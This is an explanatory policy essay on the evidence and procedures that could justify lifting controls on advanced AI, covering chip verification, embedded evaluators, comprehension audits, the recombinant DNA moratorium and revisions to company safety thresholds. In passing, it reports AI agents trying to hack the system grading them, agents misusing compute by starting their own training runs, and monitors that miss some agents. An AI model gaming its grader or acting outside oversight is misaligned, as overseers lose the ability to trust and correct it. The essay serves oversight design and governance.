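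Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, plans location checks for cloud companies outside the United States. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the company has given no start date, and that CSET, a research centre, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually precise enough to show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

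Plan A assumes that each country hides as many chips as it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the missing 1.5% of chips. But hidden chips become more useful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, 1.5% of today's chips could do as much in four and a half years as all of them can now. Because research under the plan is public, a secret project would get many of these improvements without discovering them itself. It would still lag behind the open projects, which would have the same algorithms and far more chips.

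### How Plan A's slowdown ends

The slowdown therefore cannot last indefinitely. Alexander also worries that the deal might collapse, as other arms-control agreements have, and that better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to track. Because of these risks, the plan is to make progress as quickly as safety allows while verification still works.

In the early 2030s, the two countries set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant human experts. They use these AI systems to work on alignment and keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where other AI systems watch them and refer anything suspicious to people. When researchers are very certain that AI is fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons.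 Human leaders continue to make everyday policy.

Superintelligence comes soon afterwards in the scenario, but Alexander writes that this is for the sake of the story. He thinks superintelligence should require stronger proof of safety, and he would be willing to wait until 2100 if AI systems that people had good reason to trust advised it. Plan A's control therefore ends when safeguards have matured, not on a set date. Verification gives the two countries enough confidence in each other to keep the control until then.

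The plan also leaves a large stock of chips in place. Davidson calls them "dry tinder", according to *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, because a country could quickly redirect them to capabilities research if the deal broke down. Domestic caps have the same problem. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company at the 15% cap could more than quadruple its computing power for capabilities research on the day the cap ended, without buying any chips. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger and might be easier to enforce, but it would leave fewer chips for customers and safety research.

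### Evaluators inside AI companies

Chip counts reveal little about whether a company's safeguards work as it claims. Checking that requires seeing how its staff build and use their models. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models' alignment. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has committed to this arrangement, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

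An evaluator with this access could learn that a monitor does not cover some of the company's agents, or that nobody reads its alerts. A test of the finished model would not reveal either problem. But the public would still depend on the evaluators' word, as it does with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. China would be unlikely to relax its own controls because an American organisation had vouched for an American company, so embedded evaluators seem better suited to domestic limits.

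Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, suggest what evaluators might look for. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and it sets two thresholds. A company passes the first when going without AI agents would cost it more productivity in software research than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, it should:

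- thoroughly understand the details of how it trains and tests its AI systems that matter for safety;
- be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting their own training runs.

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Before then, the company should:

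- promptly tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research;
- have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software.

Anthropic has probably passed the first threshold. If AI agents more than double what its staff can do, losing the agents would reduce output more than losing half the staff would, and employees report gains far above that. Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that started then might still not be ready.

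They describe the thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action, and set no condition for lifting a control. The four measures could still serve as minimum conditions for allowing automated research to continue. Verified disclosures would help with the second measure, since a log of every job would also record jobs that AI agents started without permission. The log would have to be secure against the agents themselves, which is a concern after OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that was grading them.

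### Testing whether staff understand AI's research

Clymer and colleagues' first measure requires developers to understand their own systems, which is becoming harder. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis.

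An auditor chooses a piece of research, such as a change in how the company trains a model. Hundreds of AI agents may have done the work, but the people who directed it and accepted the results are responsible for it. The auditor studies the research without telling them, then calls them to a meeting on notice too short for them to learn what they never understood. For up to about 90 minutes, they explain the design, the code, the results and the ways it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important question, at least one of them must give an adequate answer.

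If they fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including for internal use. It may resume releases once the auditor verifies that the problem is fixed. After repeated failures, the whole team can lose its authority to release anything. This exit criterion is unusually clear, and people can meet it however capable AI has become. The rule also limits the rate of progress while it applies, because a company cannot keep releasing research faster than its staff can understand it.

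The audits are better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at proving that none has occurred. If staff do not understand a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they do not understand 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Even if all 17 audits pass, staff could still fail to understand up to about 16% of projects, at 95% confidence.

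Passing the audit is also a modest achievement, because staff don't have to explain a model's behavior any better than the industry generally can, and the industry understands little of it. Staff could understand every step of a model's training and still miss a hidden aim in it.

### Research that inspectors can't see

Computing power is convenient to verify because it is physical, measurable and concentrated in few hands. The UN (2025) lists its amount and allocation among the facts about AI that inspectors could check now or soon. Ideas are much harder to verify. A researcher can think of a better algorithm without using a chip, and an AI agent can devise one while appearing to do the same work as a customer service agent.

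This limits what electrical monitoring can achieve. Kimpson's detector can distinguish training from inference, but it treats all inference as permitted, whether the model is helping a customer or designing its successor. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction even harder to draw, because part of training consists of the model attempting tasks, which Larsen and Dean count as internal inference.

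Small experiments are also easy to miss. They fall outside a rule that covers only large training runs, and researchers can spread them over many machines. A company's logs could reveal them, but only if the company logs everything and labels it honestly. One experiment may both test a safeguard and teach researchers how to build a better model, so an auditor can misclassify it even when the logs are honest.

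These gaps matter less if researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. Under an inference-only rule, a million AI agents could propose new algorithms but could not test them at scale. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues more generally that strictly governing even one part of the AI production process can be useful. But untested ideas would still accumulate into what Lifland calls a "software overhang", and spies could steal them before training resumed.

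Plan A would start with inference-only rules and permit verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on those rules but warns against putting nearly all the effort into them. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. It also matters more for ending the controls, because if inspectors can only tell whether any training is happening, the first relaxation of a ban has to be large.

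### Whether people act on the evidence

Another criticism of Plan A is that it can verify computers but not how people act on the results. Somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a secret project, and whether a safety case is sound. Even when the monitoring works, people can explain away what it shows. The plan's own list of possible failures includes regulators who defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders who underestimate a risk because they want their project to succeed.

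Supporters can reply that Plan A relies on incentives instead of good character. It deliberately leaves each country able to destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal collapses, so neither gains much by openly breaking it. This is a good answer for breaches that both sides can recognise, but a weaker one when the evidence is ambiguous and leaders can interpret it however suits them. Threatening to destroy data centres is also too extreme a response to most discrepancies.

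Embedded evaluators can find weaknesses without getting them fixed in time. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for such evaluators. Silicon Valley Bank had supervisors like these, and the Federal Reserve's review of its failure found that they had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed.

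Governments can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what happens if a result is bad or missing. Bodkin and colleagues do this for comprehension audits. A failed audit pauses releases without a new decision by the company's leaders, and the pause continues during an appeal. If the responsible staff don't attend the meeting in time, the work stops until they do. A government could apply the same rule to chip counts and compute disclosures. A company or country that wanted a control relaxed would then have to resolve any discrepancy first.

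## Lifting controls because the threat is understood differently

A government can also lift a control because new evidence shows that a step on the feared path to harm is less likely, or society better defended, than officials thought. The AI is as capable as before, and its safeguards may not have changed. In the beach example, the town discovers that the dangerous current runs well away from the swimmers.

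Suppose officials see a 50% chance that AI will greatly speed up AI research, a 40% chance that people would then be unable to check the new models, and a 50% chance that an unchecked model would cause a catastrophe. Together, these imply a 10% chance of catastrophe by this path. If experiments showed that people could check models far better than expected, and officials cut the 40% to 4%, that chance would fall to 1%. But if an unrelated path to catastrophe had a 5% chance, the total risk would fall only from 14.5% to about 6%. Evidence that lowers the risk from one path justifies lifting only the controls meant to block that path.

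A threat can look smaller for three different reasons:

- **The original estimate was wrong.** The hazard was never as large as people feared, so the control was unnecessary.
- **The world has adapted.** The hazard was real, but people have become less exposed or less vulnerable to it. The control can end for as long as the adaptation lasts.
- **The danger has moved elsewhere.** If a rival publishes an equally capable model, a company gains little by holding back its own. The control has become less useful, but the risk has not fallen, and officials may need a different control.

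### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The best-documented case of scientists revising their view of a threat concerns recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Scientists usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies it as it multiplies. In 1971, Paul Berg at Stanford was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the work. Peterson (2010) reports in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many early researchers in the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs.

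In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked for the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

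About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether paused recombinant DNA research should resume. They voted to resume most of it under strict precautions, with only four or five opposed (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The moratorium ended after seven months because scientists had designed safeguards, though they still knew little about how dangerous the molecules were.

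The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments and assigned the rest two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria, and its middle level required a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH could enforce the rules by withholding funds, but private companies followed them voluntarily.

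The rules then loosened in steps, which Johnson (1982) lists in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and none required for some |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further experiments, and fewer notifications to NIH |
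| July 1981 | Exemption for most research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

### What the experiments found

The relaxation depended mostly on what scientists learned about K-12. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Researchers had fed K-12 to volunteers and found that it usually died out within days. Others had given it genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery, and it still did not cause the disease.

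NIH also commissioned a test under conditions chosen to make the hazard as likely as possible to appear. Scientists inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12. Mice that ate or were injected with the live bacteria did not become infected. Injections of some purified preparations containing two joined copies of the viral DNA did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself. The test supported the view that K-12 was a poor vehicle for infection, but it did not show that every recombinant molecule was harmless.

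At first, laboratory experience was weaker evidence than the findings about K-12, because those findings explained why an escape should be harmless. By late 1977, scientists had completed more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. If each study carried the same risk, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1.2% per study. Most of the work had also taken place under containment.

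They left some questions open, because it is easier to show that K-12 cannot become a dangerous germ than to show that it will never pass a harmful gene to a hardier bacterium. In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright uses the episode to study how a technical controversy closes, and she disputes that the policy simply followed the science.

### Evidence and pressure

The dates partly support Wright's view. NIH first relaxed the rules in December 1978. The mouse results did not appear until 1979, partly because opponents had sued to stop the study. NIH adopted its full plan for assessing the risks only in September 1979.

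Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and scientists also lobbied hard against legislation. Some who had called for the moratorium now argued that their fears had been exaggerated and that a law would do harm. Controls also now threatened to hold back more useful work. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet, but within a few years bacteria were making human insulin.

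Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that it was clear within six months that the guidelines needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely E. coli K-12 was to start an epidemic. NIH had also failed to include a procedure for changing the rules, so they barely changed for two and a half years while environmental groups and lawyers contested the revision.

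The rules therefore seem to have loosened because of evidence, while pressure influenced how far they loosened and contributed to Congress never passing a law. Lobbying did not always succeed. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. The NIH committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory. By 1983, Talbot could report that laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without a demonstrated hazard.

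Controls could be lifted this way partly because K-12 was the same strain in 1981 as in 1976, so what scientists learned about it stayed true. AI does not stay fixed like this, and evidence that one model cannot do something dangerous applies much less to its successor.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. The company announced the model in February but published only a version less than a tenth of its full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

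By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had been able to misuse the smaller versions, so this was better evidence than a complete ban would have produced. But readers found the text fairly convincing, researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI's detector missed about 5% of the full model's output. Two graduate students had published their own replica in August, so withholding the original no longer achieved much.

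OpenAI was probably right that GPT-2 would do little harm. But that conclusion applied to a weak model, and in 2023 the company listed persuasion among the serious dangers of more capable models.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

That list was part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards. The December 2023 version tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Under it, OpenAI rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high".

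OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing technology, and either too sudden or too lasting to remedy.

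OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that much of the problem needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

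None of these reasons is evidence that the models had become less persuasive or that people had learned to resist them. OpenAI moved responsibility for the risk to other policies, which have no threshold at which the company must stop and add safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, objects that persuasion is no longer even on the secondary list of risks that OpenAI merely studies. By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

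### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three leading companies have also rewritten the thresholds that matter most for AI acceleration:

| Company | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: two years of average 2018–24 progress in one year, measured in effective computing power | 2026: overall capability growing at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause |
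| OpenAI | 2023: a model does AI research entirely by itself, for example by finding and testing a way to halve the computing power needed | 2025: a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: people can use a model, or have used it, to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–24 rate | September 2025: people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially |

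These are Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest thresholds, and both companies also set lower ones. In March 2025, Anthropic separated the ability to replace an entry-level researcher from the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, so it could attach different safeguards to each. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

The companies presented these revisions mainly as clarifications, and some are improvements. Overall capability is closer than computing power to what people fear. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

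But several changes would delay the trigger. Anthropic now compares progress with the fastest earlier pace instead of the average. If the average had been 10 points a year on some index and the fastest sustained pace 15, the threshold would rise from 20 points to 30. Google DeepMind's earlier wording covered a model that could cause an acceleration, but the later wording applies only once the acceleration happens. OpenAI's speed test would trigger even later. If "several months" means three, the company could make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the test. The alternative test, a superhuman AI researcher, might trigger earlier, but OpenAI has not said exactly how it would recognise one.

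Commitments about what happens after a trigger have changed too. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone in February 2026, arguing that stopping while less careful developers continued could leave the world less safe. Its argument was that one company's control does little good, not that the danger had shrunk. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at the top threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that it had not yet specified them, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* made the same complaint in 2026. Without those specifications, there is no usable criterion for ending the halt.

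Companies sometimes apply their thresholds strictly. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, after rating earlier models no higher than "high". This standard required evidence that the model was safe. A consistent exit criterion would require the same, so a company could relax its precautions only once it could rule the capability out.

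### How far AI researchers disagree

Company staff and academics often interpret the evidence on automated research differently. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025, only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between generating good research ideas and executing them, and often expected AI to have more trouble generating them.

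Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One person with company experience said that colleagues had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, and some feared that colleagues would think they were cranks if they discussed an intelligence explosion. Company researchers are not neutral either, since people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies also want to impress investors.

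Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random. The interviews are still useful because 22 participants discussed what progress would look like or what would change their minds. One company researcher named a time horizon of 40 hours. A researcher at a nonprofit suggested a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or a system that could train a model with seven billion parameters by itself. A doctoral student wanted AI to propose a new training method and show that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters.

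People who agree on such signs in advance may still disagree later. Anthropic's staff later reported a twelvefold gain, yet METR estimated that progress had only about doubled. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems. Anthropic saw this as a warning sign, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought it showed that AI was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap". Both views predict that the share of code written by AI will rise, so a rise can't show which view is right.

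### Findings that should change the threat model

More useful evidence would come from results that the two sides expect to differ:

| Question | Finding that favours relaxation | Finding that favours tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Do better AI systems keep speeding up research? | Over several generations, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires | Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips |
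| Does computing power limit research? | Ten times as much AI labour barely changes the pace | AI learns to predict large experiments from small ones |
| Can AI choose what to study? | Its proposals still lose to people's in blind comparisons, even as its coding improves | Its proposals beat those of leading researchers |
| Can people check the results? | Reviewers find planted flaws as fast as AI produces work | The backlog of unchecked work keeps growing |
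| Can defenders keep up? | They repair security flaws faster than new models expose them | Attackers exploit flaws before defenders can repair them |

The first three questions mainly concern the rate of progress. Favourable answers to them, such as an r well below 1, would justify relaxing a control on acceleration, but not a control on a model that is already dangerous. The last two questions concern safeguards and society's defences, so they also bear on the level of capability.

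A bottleneck also has to last. If each new generation of models had a 30% chance of removing it, it would survive three generations about a third of the time, so officials who relaxed controls at that point would often be relying on luck. They would have better grounds for relaxing controls if they understood why the bottleneck persisted, as scientists understood why K-12 was harmless. A physical limit on how fast chips can run an experiment is more reassuring than current models' poor judgement, which the next model might improve on.

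### When a control has become expensive

An organisation that finds a control burdensome has a reason to judge the threat less serious. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of company insiders that its stronger security standard had to protect its models from. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been sensible, since stopping a trusted employee with extensive access is very hard. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had learned something about the threat or had found the safeguard too difficult.

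Criteria written in advance make such changes easier to recognise. A government could state which findings would justify relaxing controls before it knew which companies would benefit. However, one forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. Another interviewee warned that a line drawn too early could block useful research and one drawn too late would have no effect. Five participants clearly preferred disclosure requirements to fixed limits.

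A government can reduce this problem by setting the procedure for changing a threshold in advance, as NIH eventually did. The revised guidelines of 1978 came with a document explaining each change and why officials had rejected others. NIH sent the draft to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. After that, anyone could propose an amendment. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and then published its decision. The rules changed about every three months, so officials could relax them a little at a time and reverse a mistake before it spread far.

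OpenAI has adopted a limited version of this, under which it may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are good conditions, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them.

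Independent reviewers could make that judgement more credible. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that outside organisations tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none assessed self-improvement. Dean Ball, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, proposes private bodies that would check whether companies keep their safety promises, much as auditors check financial statements. He thinks it is too early for governments to write the technical standards. He also warns that the reviewers could become too close to the companies, make it too expensive for new firms to compete, or turn the work into box-checking.

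The choice of reviewers matters as much as their independence. Too few of the scientists who wrote the 1976 guidelines were experts on infection, and NIH later added lawyers, environmental specialists and others to its committee. A panel on automated AI research made up only of company staff or only of academics would probably reproduce the division that the interviews found. The panel should include both groups, along with people who study security and institutions, and should publish any dissent.

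A government may still decide that a control's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. That can be a reasonable decision even if the danger has not lessened, but officials should say that this is the reason. They could then lift the control and leave the warning in place, so that companies and the public would know the threat remained.
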